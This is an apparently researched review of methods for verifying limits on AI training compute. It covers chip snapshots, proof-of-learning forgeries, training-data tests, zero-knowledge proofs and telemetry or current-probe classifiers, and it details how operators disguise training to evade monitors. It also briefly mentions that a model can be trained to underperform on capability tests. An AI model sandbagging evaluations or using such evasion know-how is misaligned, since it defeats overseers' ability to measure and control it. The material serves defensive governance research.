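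A more serious problem is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs that have no weights to save, and Shavit concedes that there is "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, the verifier has to exempt some chips from monitoring, so its conclusion covers only the chips that the operator has agreed to have monitored.

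In the worked example, the forbidden run needs less than 4% of the operator's chips, or less than 10% at the more realistic speed. If the operator can exempt that many for weather forecasting, the run fits on unmonitored chips, and inspecting the other chips won't find it. Shavit hopes that verifiers can press operators to put more of their chips under monitoring over time. Exempt chips could also save occasional copies of their memory and code for later examination, but then someone has to classify the code, which the snapshots were supposed to avoid.

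The operator also has to keep transcripts of its small runs, because a shard of a small run looks the same as a shard of a large one. Each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) nevertheless rates on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible, with a time frame of one to five years, and describes it as worth attempting with existing chips.

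### Forged training histories

The verifier also has to recognise a false transcript. It can't repeat every training run in full, because that would take as much computing as all the developers use together. Shavit borrows a less computing-intensive check from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, who designed it partly for disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not their training history, so the real owner can prove its claim by producing that history.

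During training, the owner saves the weights every k steps and records which data went into each step. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. It then takes a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k steps with the recorded data, and compares its own result W′ₜ₊ₖ with the owner's next checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance between them is below a tolerance δ, which allows for hardware noise:

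‖W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ < δ

The verifier saves computation by repeating only the few segments in which the weights changed most, because it assumes that a forged history would contain suspiciously large jumps. Jia and colleagues argued from theory and experiments that a thief working backwards from the final weights would need at least as much computation as the original training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon showed that forgeries could exploit the tolerance for noise and pass the check with less computing time than honest training. They tested small image classifiers (ResNet-20 and ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of 50,000 small training images each, and a ResNet-18 on ten categories of the larger ImageNet collection. The honest CIFAR runs took 78,000 steps. Forging saved time as long as the forged history wasn't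 too long, and producing one on the slowest of four GPU types still took less time than honest training on the fastest.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, re-examined these attacks. They could not get one to work, and another worked only if the forger could choose how often to save checkpoints, which a sensible verifier would set itself. But they also found attacks on the same two CIFAR models that needed less computation and didn't depend on this choice. In one, the forger did no training, used about as much computation per checkpoint as a single forward pass, and passed even when the verifier repeated every step. In the other, the forger could predict which segments the verifier would repeat, and made sure those were genuine.

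The verifier could stop all the attacks known at the time by scaling the tolerance to the size of each weight change. Fang and colleagues still concluded that nobody can currently prove any version of the check secure, because researchers don't understand training noise well enough and don't know whether someone who has the final weights can construct a false history with little compute. They tried to steer a freshly initialised model to the known weights by reordering the training data or inventing new data, but failed. The successful forgeries exploited gaps in the verifier's checking, and none was a real second training run that ended at the same weights. Shavit's idea depends on such second runs being hard to find, so these attacks do not refute it.

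*PoLO* (2025) avoids repeating training steps altogether. Each saved version of the model carries a watermark derived from the previous version, and the verifier checks the watermarks and the model's accuracy. The earlier forgeries fail against this method because they rely on the verifier repeating steps. But the method provides no evidence about the training data, so it is more useful to a model's owner than to a regulator.

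An AI company hiding a forbidden training run is in a stronger position than a model thief, because it has the true transcript to alter and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on a forgery. Shavit therefore sets a stricter standard, "proof-of-training-transcript". The verifier should need no more than time J to check a transcript, and no forger should be able to produce, in less than time F, a substantially different transcript that is likely to pass. Ideally, F would be far longer than the original run took. No known protocol meets this standard for large models.

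The chip snapshots give the verifier evidence that proof-of-learning lacks. In the worked example, the run would leave about 11,500 snapshots on its chips, and a sample of 62 chips would contain about seven on average. A forged history would have to match the weights in each sampled snapshot, all taken at moments the operator didn't choose.

Shavit also suggests requiring every run to start from weights produced by a public random number generator and a short seed. The verifier could then catch an operator who falsely claims that a snapshot shows random starting weights from before any training, or who splits one long run into several short ones that each start where the last one ended. The operator could also log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what weights will be in memory at the next snapshot. Hashing the data in advance doesn't work for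 reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during the run.

### Checking the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed several of these ideas and tested them on language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They let the verifier see the whole transcript and left confidentiality to future work. Like Shavit, they allowed for a forger who can use more computation than the original training did.

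To prevent the operator from choosing convenient starting weights or arranging the data to fit a forgery, they derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the pieces of training data and r is a number the operator picks, which lets it repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. An operator that trained on one dataset and later declares another would therefore have to explain why its checkpoints don't fit the order that the declared dataset produces.

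The verifier can check the order because models briefly memorise what they have just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a piece of data d and weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. M is typically highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and then declines. The verifier takes a small sample of the data from each segment and sees whether M peaks at the right checkpoint. If a checkpoint is invented, the peak is missing. This needs only forward passes, so the verifier can afford to test every segment and save retraining for the suspicious ones.

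Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training. The new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the original training when run on a 1% sample of the data.

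They tried these tests on several kinds of forgery. When they joined two different training runs, the verifier could see an abrupt change in the weights, and the later model showed no trace of the earlier data. When they filled the gap with invented checkpoints, the usual peaks in memorisation disappeared. If an operator had skipped some of the declared data, the verifier could estimate an upper limit on how much was missing, accurately enough to distinguish honest segments from ones with as little as 5% of the data left out.

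Undeclared data are harder to find, because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorised a text the verifier has never seen. Choi and colleagues added extra data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% computer code. The memorisation test did not detect the addition in either case. But the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and repeating it with only the declared data gave a noticeably different result.

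An operator that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments would escape these tests. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and ten of them contain undeclared data that causes no visible jump in the weights. If the verifier repeats 20 randomly chosen segments, it has about an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten. For a 90% chance, it would have to repeat about a fifth of the run.

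Training transcripts make some rules easier to enforce than others. An operator that conceals half of a run's computation has to falsify much of the transcript, so retraining randomly chosen segments would probably expose it. A rule against training on weapons research is much harder to enforce, because a relatively small collection of documents may be enough to break it. Choi and colleagues say that their methods can't yet detect copyright violations or implanted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), and that an attacker could also insert a backdoor through very small changes to the weights. A combination of forgeries might also pass tests that would catch each one separately.

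The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the operator can't derive a seed from data that don't exist yet. It therefore covers less of training than it did in 2023, as reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share.

### Signing every training step

A newer approach records the data as the model trains on it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) takes this approach to make claims in machine learning papers easier to trust, such as the claim that a model hadn't already seen the test questions. For every update, the software signs a record of the weights before and after, the optimizer state, and the batch of data. It chains each record to the previous one and reruns a random selection of updates to check that they follow the declared procedure.

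Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies them by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can leave this result the same only if it affects many weights at once, which makes the change easier to detect when the step is repeated. They tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training a model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

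The record captures each batch when the model trains on it, so in principle it could also cover reinforcement learning, although Liu and Sharma tested only ordinary language model training. It could also expose undeclared data that memorisation tests miss, since every update has to appear in the chain. A slowdown of up to 19% is still considerable, and Shavit remarked that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

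All of this depends on the program that signs the records. In the fast version, it runs on the trainer's own computer, disguised so that the trainer can't easily alter or imitate it. Liu and Sharma describe this protection as an engineering assumption, and a government with a large budget might well defeat it. It would be better to run the signing program in the chip's firmware, but nobody has yet shown it working there. The chain also covers only the run it was started for. A company could leave other runs unrecorded, so the verifier would still need snapshots or something similar to account for the remaining chips.

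### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to check training without a trusted cluster and without revealing the model. They convince another party that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. The operator first publishes commitments to its data and weights, which, like hashes, fix the contents without showing them. It then proves that running the declared training algorithm on those data produced those weights. The verifier doesn't have to repeat any training, and the proof covers every segment, leaving none unchecked for a forger to exploit.

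Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. *zkDL* (2023) was an early attempt to reduce this computation by combining the proofs for different layers and training steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. They call proofs of full training "prohibitively expensive" for the kind of models behind current chatbots.

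Proofs are more practical for fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving a step of 2,048 tokens takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter. Checking the proof of a step takes about 8 milliseconds, and checking the final proof for the run takes less than 0.2 seconds. Even at 17 seconds a step, a billion tokens would take one such prover about 95 days, and large models are trained on trillions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still describes adapters as the natural starting point for proofs of training.

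Once a developer has provided a proof of training, an auditor could ask further questions without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer proves once that its committed weights came from its committed dataset. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the weights and dataset, with a proof that the result is correct. This would suit checks on whether training data follows rules about its content, but the developer must first pay to compute the proof of training.

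Liang and colleagues avoid that work by having the developer prove the finished model's score on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to the test. Proving the model's main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion, regardless of the length of the training run.

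Such a proof could support a rule about what models are able to do, but it doesn't show how much computation or what data went into the model, and it doesn't connect the model to a chip. Liang and colleagues use a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a verifier could not directly match their commitment to the hash in a chip's log. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may also be misleading, because a developer can train a model to score below its actual ability, and the proof would still correctly certify the score.

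## Experiments that classify workloads from the chip's own counters

To check a transcript or a proof, a verifier needs the operator to store checkpoints, data and settings and let somebody examine them. A workload classifier needs only measurements that the chip already makes. If a classifier worked well enough, a verifier could use it to find undeclared training without seeing code, data or weights.

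Earlier experiments showed that classifiers can tell AI from other computing when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested what happens when the operator disguises its training.

### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, Nvidia's standard monitoring library, which does not measurably slow the running job. They recorded nine readings from each chip once a second: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the connection to the host computer.

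None of the nine readings counts floating-point operations, and some are crude. Processor utilization, for example, shows how much of the time the chip was running something, not how much work it was doing. *Beyond nvidia-smi*, a FOSDEM conference talk on monitoring tools, compares relying on such readings to judging how busy a highway is by checking whether it has any cars on it.

The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Each run used up to eight chips. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised. The undisguised ones ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Most of the 352 inference runs used language models. The other 185 runs included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total, so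 a typical run lasted a few minutes.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each. Some features describe the level and spread of a reading, and others its pattern over time, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, as it may when a chip repeats the same training step. They then used labelled examples to train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (400 in this case). Each tree sorts a window through yes-or-no tests on its features, and the trees' combined vote gives a probability that the chip was training.

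The patterns matter because single quantities overlap too much between training and other workloads. On one data-center chip, Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, for 286 configurations that did no training. In 35% of them, it fell within the range typical of training. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, reached 89.8% accuracy with the same 166 features, compared with 98.2% for the random forest.

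The choice of chip mattered little as long as the training data covered enough hardware. A classifier trained on eight of the GPU models was right at least 99% of the time on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips.

### Five rounds of disguise and detection

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, tested them on the existing classifier, and then retrained it on recordings of the disguised workloads. They also added features along the way. After the third round, for example, the classifier used the total energy consumed and the relation between power and memory use.

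The table gives the share of disguised training that each version of the classifier detected. In the first round, the existing classifier had been trained only on undisguised work.

| Round | Class of disguise | Existing classifier | Retrained with this disguise | Retrained with other disguises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
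| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of methods | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Disguised training shared between chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Disguises based on knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often worked until the classifier was retrained on examples of them, and then stopped working altogether. Rahman and Tajdari could label those examples correctly because they knew which runs were disguised. A real verifier that missed a disguise would label the recording as inference, and would have no correctly labeled example of it to retrain on until an informant, an inspection or some other method exposed the operator.

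### Testing on a held-out strategy

The 98.2% in the paper's summary comes from a pooled test on 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been tested. Runs with the same disguise could be in both the training and the test data, so the figure shows how well the classifier recognises disguises included in its training data.

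Held-out-strategy testing removes this advantage. Rahman and Tajdari sorted their disguises into 20 families. To test one family, they trained the classifier only on ordinary workloads and disguises from other families. This is closer to what a verifier would face, because a well-prepared operator will avoid disguises the verifier is known to have studied.

In this test, the classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on the 18 families designed without inside knowledge of it, and 92.2% when the two families designed with such knowledge are included. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who measured a chip's current with an external probe, cite 98.2% as the held-out result in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, but the original figures show that it comes from the pooled test.

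Even 92.2% is flattering, because the average gives each family equal weight. If Rahman and Tajdari had invented ten more disguises that were easy to detect, the average would have gone up without making any operator's task harder. An operator needs only one disguise that works. The classifier detected 15 of the 20 families at least 90% of the time, and these were the other five:

| Held-out family | Detected |
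|---|---|
| Training that keeps the chip lightly used | 59.1% |
| Training with automatically regulated utilization | 80.4% |
| Training mixed with inference | 87.3% |
| The same mixture, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87.4% |
| Adapter training mixed with inference, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 42.6% |

The hardest case used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way of training an adapter. LoRA changes few numbers, so it leaves a fainter trace, and the surrounding inference hides most of that trace. As with training by forward passes alone, an operator who hides training this way can do only a limited kind of training. LoRA can adapt a finished model to a new task, but it is a poor way to build a large model from scratch. For a verifier using this classifier, hidden fine-tuning is therefore a greater concern than a hidden training run of record size.

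Rahman and Tajdari's results for several chips support this. They tested four families of multi-chip disguise, and the classifier detected each at least 99.6% of the time, even when that family was left out of the classifier's training data. They attribute this to the data that chips must exchange during training, which gives the operator one more thing to disguise. However, all four families are versions of just two ideas, mixing training with inference and updating a model while it serves users. Leaving out one family still left its close relatives in the classifier's training data, so the test was easier than one with an entirely new kind of disguise. The largest machine tested had only eight chips, whereas a large training run uses thousands spread over many machines.

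The experiment's inference runs did not include serving many users at once, which is what most of an AI company's inference chips do. Its categories of ordinary training left out reinforcement learning. Even a perfect classifier could give an unhelpful answer for reinforcement learning, since the correct label for most of the machines in the Olmo 3 run would have been inference.

Rahman and Tajdari also wrote every disguise in PyTorch. They did not test disguises that use custom low-level programs for the chip, which large AI companies routinely write.

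### Whether the operator knows the classifier

In the fifth round, the simulated operator could examine the classifier and design its training to be classified as harmless. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the program. On this view, the fifth round is a stress test, and the earlier rounds are a better guide to ordinary conditions.

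This may be right for a cloud company that monitors its customers, since it can keep the classifier secret and change it without telling anyone. But if two rival governments agreed to limit training, neither would accept accusations from a program it could not inspect, because the other might have built in a bias or a hidden fault. Both would want a copy before they signed, so neither would need to steal one. Some designers of verification hardware, including Petrie, already want the whole system to be open for this reason. Under such a treaty, operators would normally have full knowledge of the classifier.

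The 43–87% in the table comes from disguises designed against the fourth-round classifier and then tested on a later one. A government with a copy of the current classifier could design its disguise against that version, so a verifier can better judge the government's chances from how these disguises did against the classifier they were built to defeat, which detected as few as 6% of them. Retraining the classifier would help only until the government was given the new version too. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether more rounds would eventually produce a classifier that still works when the operator can inspect it, or whether an operator with access can always defeat it, and how much training speed the operator would lose by doing so.

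The parties could publish the classifier and keep only the measurement times secret. This would help against an operator that trains in short bursts to avoid being measured, but not against one that runs a steady mixture of training and inference, which looks the same at any moment.

Secrecy may be weaker than it seems in the domestic case too. Rahman and Tajdari have published their classifier and the code for their workloads so that others can look for weaknesses. A well-funded operator could use these to train a substitute for the regulator's secret version and test disguises on it. Disguises that work on the substitute would not always work on the secret version, but the operator would have some knowledge of what might work.

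### How many alarms would be right

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how far a verifier can trust an individual alarm. In the pooled test, the classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows (its false-positive rate). About 97% of its alarms were correct. But from these figures, slightly more than half of the test windows were training, far more than a verifier would expect on chips declared to be serving customers.

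Suppose instead that 1% of the monitored windows contain forbidden training and the rest contain none. Out of 10,000 windows:

Forbidden training flagged: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99

Other work flagged: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303

Share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 303) ≈ 25%

Three in four alarms would be false, even though the classifier is about 97% accurate on this mix. Training is about 32 times as likely as other work to trigger an alarm, but only 1 workload in 100 is training. If the operator used the disguise that was hardest to detect, under which the classifier caught training 42.6% of the time, only about 12% of alarms would be correct.

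A single chip produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day. In a data center with 10,000 chips, the verifier would receive about 870,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate one by one.

A sensible verifier would combine results from several windows before raising an alarm. If errors in different windows were independent, two flagged windows in a row would raise the probability of forbidden training from 25% to 91%. But errors are likely to come in groups, because a customer's job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at one o'clock. A hundred flagged windows from that job may provide little more evidence than one. To know how much repetition helps, the verifier needs the false-alarm rate for whole jobs, measured on the kinds of jobs that honest operators run.

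Because the classifier gives a probability, the verifier can also adjust the threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid falsely accusing its customers. They don't claim that an alarm is conclusive by itself, and the arithmetic is a good reason to use alarms only to decide what to examine next.

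The example also makes the verifier's task easier by assuming that all training on these chips is forbidden. If the rule allows small training jobs, the classifier will still correctly flag them as training. An alarm cannot be used to determine the size of the model or whether the computation counts towards a threshold.

### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that operators cannot eliminate the extra energy that training uses. Because of the backward pass, training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but it cannot update the weights without doing the extra computation. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as operators learn to disguise other features.

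The ratio of three is sound for ordinary training, but it applies to each token, and the log does not count tokens. A chip running inference at full power for an hour can use just as much energy as a chip training at full power for an hour. It simply gets through about three times as many tokens. Let e be the energy needed to run one token through the model, D the tokens used in training and S the tokens served. The total energy is then:

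E = e(3D + S)

Suppose a log shows 300 kilowatt-hours and e, the energy needed to serve tokens, is one kilowatt-hour per million tokens. The operator may have served 300 million tokens, trained on 100 million, or done some of each. The verifier can't tell which from the energy total alone, because it has one equation with two unknowns, as it did with the total number of operations.

A trustworthy count of all tokens processed, T = D + S, would supply the missing equation:

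D = (E/e − T) / 2

If the chips processed 200 million tokens in the example, then 50 million of them went into training. Energy combined with a token count could therefore be strong evidence, provided the operator could not inflate the count. An operator could account for all the energy without any training by claiming to have served 300 million tokens. The verifier would also need a good value for e, which depends on the model and on how many users' requests the chip handles together. If e were 10% higher than the verifier assumed, only about 36 million tokens would have gone into training, and an operator accused of training could always blame inefficient serving.

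The classifier's success is not much evidence for the energy argument either. The version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for actual use works in two stages. It first uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI, and then decides whether the AI work is training or inference. For the second decision, they removed the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, partly because an operator could imitate them. That stage instead relies on the pattern of the readings over time. Rahman and Tajdari also cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which inference drew less power than training, but those describe customers who had no reason to hide anything.

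Energy is more useful for estimating how much computation took place. *FLOP around and find out*, a report on an experiment with two V100s (an older data-center chip), estimated the number of operations in training runs from the chips' own readings. For 88 configurations of language model training, the best estimates had a median error of 10.4%. Estimates from power alone had a median error of 12.9%, and adding memory and communication data to the same simple formula made them slightly worse.

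Disguising the workload roughly doubled the error. Under the strongest strategy, the median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. To allow for that worst case, a verifier would have to treat a run measured at 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as possibly reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵. That margin is usable, although the author tried only a handful of strategies and excluded any that more than doubled the chip-hours. The estimate also assumes that the chips were training. For a mixed workload, it could at most support an upper limit on total computation.

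Rahman and Tajdari also argue that mixing training with inference, or leaving chips idle, wastes so much capacity that the economics are "unviable at frontier scale". This holds if the inference is only a decoy, but an AI company with millions of users has to run a great deal of inference anyway, and the users pay for it.

The mixtures in the experiment contained 2 to 20 times as much inference as training. If that means batches of equal size, training still takes 13% of the operations in the most diluted mixture (3 parts in 23). On 100,000 chips, that is the capacity of about 13,000, while the run just under the European threshold in Shavit's example needs fewer than 10,000 chips for a month at realistic speed. The wasted capacity may therefore not be much of an obstacle for the operator. The greater obstacle is coordinating training across all those chips, which would slow the training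 down, and the classifier detected such coordination well on a small scale.

### More detailed counters

If nine coarse readings aren't enough, a verifier might ask for more detailed ones. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more detailed set, collected separately for each kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 counters and identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Their own method causes no measurable delay.

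The two methods test different things, so their accuracy figures don't show which is better. *Wave*, sept-usc's published code for the experiments, checks whether a model used for inference is at least as large as, or no larger than, the operator declared. Checking the minimum would protect a customer whose cloud provider secretly substituted a smaller, cheaper model, and checking the maximum could expose a model above a permitted size. The code tests declarations that are wrong by about a quarter, including cases where the operator splits the model's layers to make it look smaller. Wave was tested on two consumer GPUs and the H100.

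At least part of the delay comes from Nsight Compute, the tool Wave uses to collect its data. Nvidia designed it for finding slow code, not for monitoring a data center continuously. Firmware that read the same counters directly might be much faster.

A verifier who knew the model's size could calculate how many tokens the chips would have processed if they did only inference, then check whether customers received close to that many. But operators would be less willing to share such detailed records.

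### The hardware the result depends on

All of these results assume that the verifier gets genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator's software cannot alter.
- The hardware must sign the readings on their way to the verifier and mark them as fresh. Otherwise an operator could record a day of honest inference and send it again while the chips were training.
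- The chip or its host must attest to the monitoring program, since an operator could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

A verifier could avoid part of the last problem by collecting the signed readings and running the classifier on its own computer. It would still depend on the other two guarantees, and Monfared and colleagues point out that current GPUs provide only limited trusted telemetry.

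The chip's power sensor seems reasonably accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared it with a meter at the wall socket during 49 runs on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall. Several of the disguises also made the computer's main processor work much harder, which the meter picked up but the chip's counters could not. With these disguises, the rest of the machine drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work.

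Rahman has since planned a version that depends less on the monitored computer. In a Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, he explains that weaknesses in Nvidia's software, and in any operating system that runs alongside the workload, could let an operator insert false readings. He proposes replacements that include microphones, magnetic sensors and a thermal camera.

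## Experiments with measurements that do not rely on the chip's counters

Rahman's Manifund proposal is meant to stop operators from inserting false readings, but a chip's readings can mislead even if nobody has interfered with them. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared the built-in power sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power during only 25% of the running time, so the reading would not change even if the chip drew a very different amount during the other 75%. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that built-in sensors usually give averages and update slowly. Researchers who study energy use have had to run their test programs far longer than normal to get enough readings.

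Firmware could put a valid signature on an incorrect reading. A verifier with its own instrument can at least notice the error. If the chip's log shows an average of 300 watts over an hour and a meter on the power cable shows 500, the verifier knows that one of them is wrong, even if it can't tell why.

An external instrument helps less when the chip's own counters are accurate. If an operator changes its training so that the chip draws power as it would for inference, both will record the same power draw. An external measurement therefore has to contain enough information to identify disguised work, or make the work difficult to disguise.

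### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, an Nvidia data-center chip. The probe picks up the magnetic field of the current, so it does not rely on the chip's software. It took 10 million samples a second, compared with one a second in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment. However, it responds only to changes in the current, not to its steady level, so it could not have settled the disagreement over 300 or 500 watts.

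The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. They recorded 17 open models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying data. They made ten recordings of each model in each of the four uses, and ten of each non-AI workload.

Training stands out from inference mainly because of the optimizer update, which inference doesn't have. During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. The update needs only a few operations per weight, but the chip must read each weight and its adjustment from memory and write the new value back. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting and the chip draws less current.

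As in the experiment with the chip's own readings, a random forest first separated AI from other work and then training from inference. It used 30 features, mostly describing how the current's fluctuations were spread across frequencies. On models left out of its training data, it was right 97% of the time. The very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6% with only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second.

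In the inference recordings, the models generated no text and only read texts of 512 tokens, in batches of the same size as in training. This made the comparison strict, since the two jobs differed only in the task, but it left out most of what a public chatbot does. Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the training cycle of three models so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If a large run took 20 seconds per step, many five-second recordings would contain no update, and a verifier would have to record for longer.

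### What disguise cost the operator

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, ten for each disguise on each of the 17 models. For four of the models, they also measured the throughput penalty, the share of training speed lost compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The detection ranges in the table reflect variation between models.

| Class of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained without disguises | Detected after training on the other three disguises | Throughput penalty |
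|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

An operator that loses 28% of its throughput needs about 1.4 times as long for the same training, so a 30-day run would take 42 days. With a 69% loss, it needs about 3.3 times as long, or 98 days. With three of the disguises, the operator would train more slowly and almost certainly still be caught.

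A cleverer disguise might cost less, and a company with customers for the added inference would lose less than the table suggests.

Diluted LoRA was hard to detect because the update took up only about 1% of each recording, which hardly affects features calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the drop in current itself:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current / median current)

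If the current briefly falls to a third of its usual strength, the depth is 0.67, close to the typical value for diluted LoRA. The rule changes a label from inference to training if the depth is above a threshold and most of the signal during the drop is at low frequencies. The second condition excludes idle chips. With this rule, the classifier detected diluted LoRA at least 98% of the time.

They calibrated the rule only on undisguised recordings, choosing the lowest threshold at which it didn't relabel any inference or non-AI recording as training. The lack of extra false alarms on those recordings therefore isn't evidence that the rule is accurate. When they calibrated it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for the classifier trained without disguises and by 2.5 points for the one trained on the other three disguises.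 With a recording every five seconds, 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false alarms per chip per day.

Gargiulo and Kulp also wrote the rule specifically to catch diluted LoRA, so the 98% is not comparable with the results for the other three disguises, which the classifier caught without a rule made for them. The results also do not prove that the probe is better than the chip's own counters against this kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 42.6% of a similar disguise, but they had designed that disguise with knowledge of the classifier.

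All the recordings came from one GPU. They show that a single chip's current contains enough information to tell these workloads apart, but they can't show whether a classifier trained on one H200 works on another, let alone on a chip with different power circuits. They also can't show what a probe would pick up from several chips on a shared supply.

### Comparing the current with declared work

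Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested how well such classifiers transfer to new workloads on the same type of GPU. One classifier, trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings including the disguises, wrongly labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. Another, trained without the disguises, made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the chip. The classifiers were reconstructions that reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings rather than 97%, so the test is not exact. It still suggests that accuracy on one set of programs is a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

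Kimpson's own method checks only whether the current resembles the work that the operator declared. The verifier first records the chip doing that work, and a program learns the normal pattern from the recording. The program needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. With one small model of 168 million parameters, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes in the test, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but less than half an hour of that was text generation, too little to establish a reliable rate. The test did not include diluted LoRA or an operator who adapts to the monitor.

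The method depends on the first recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's chip. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to these made the monitor miss one of the hidden runs completely, without raising any alarm on declared work that might have warned the verifier. An honest mistake could be just as damaging. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when it was fitted only to text generation but its threshold was set using idle time as well. The probe measured the current correctly in both cases.

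Running known training on the chip would reveal the honest mistake, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of training when the mistake was present, but it would not reveal the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training after they were added.

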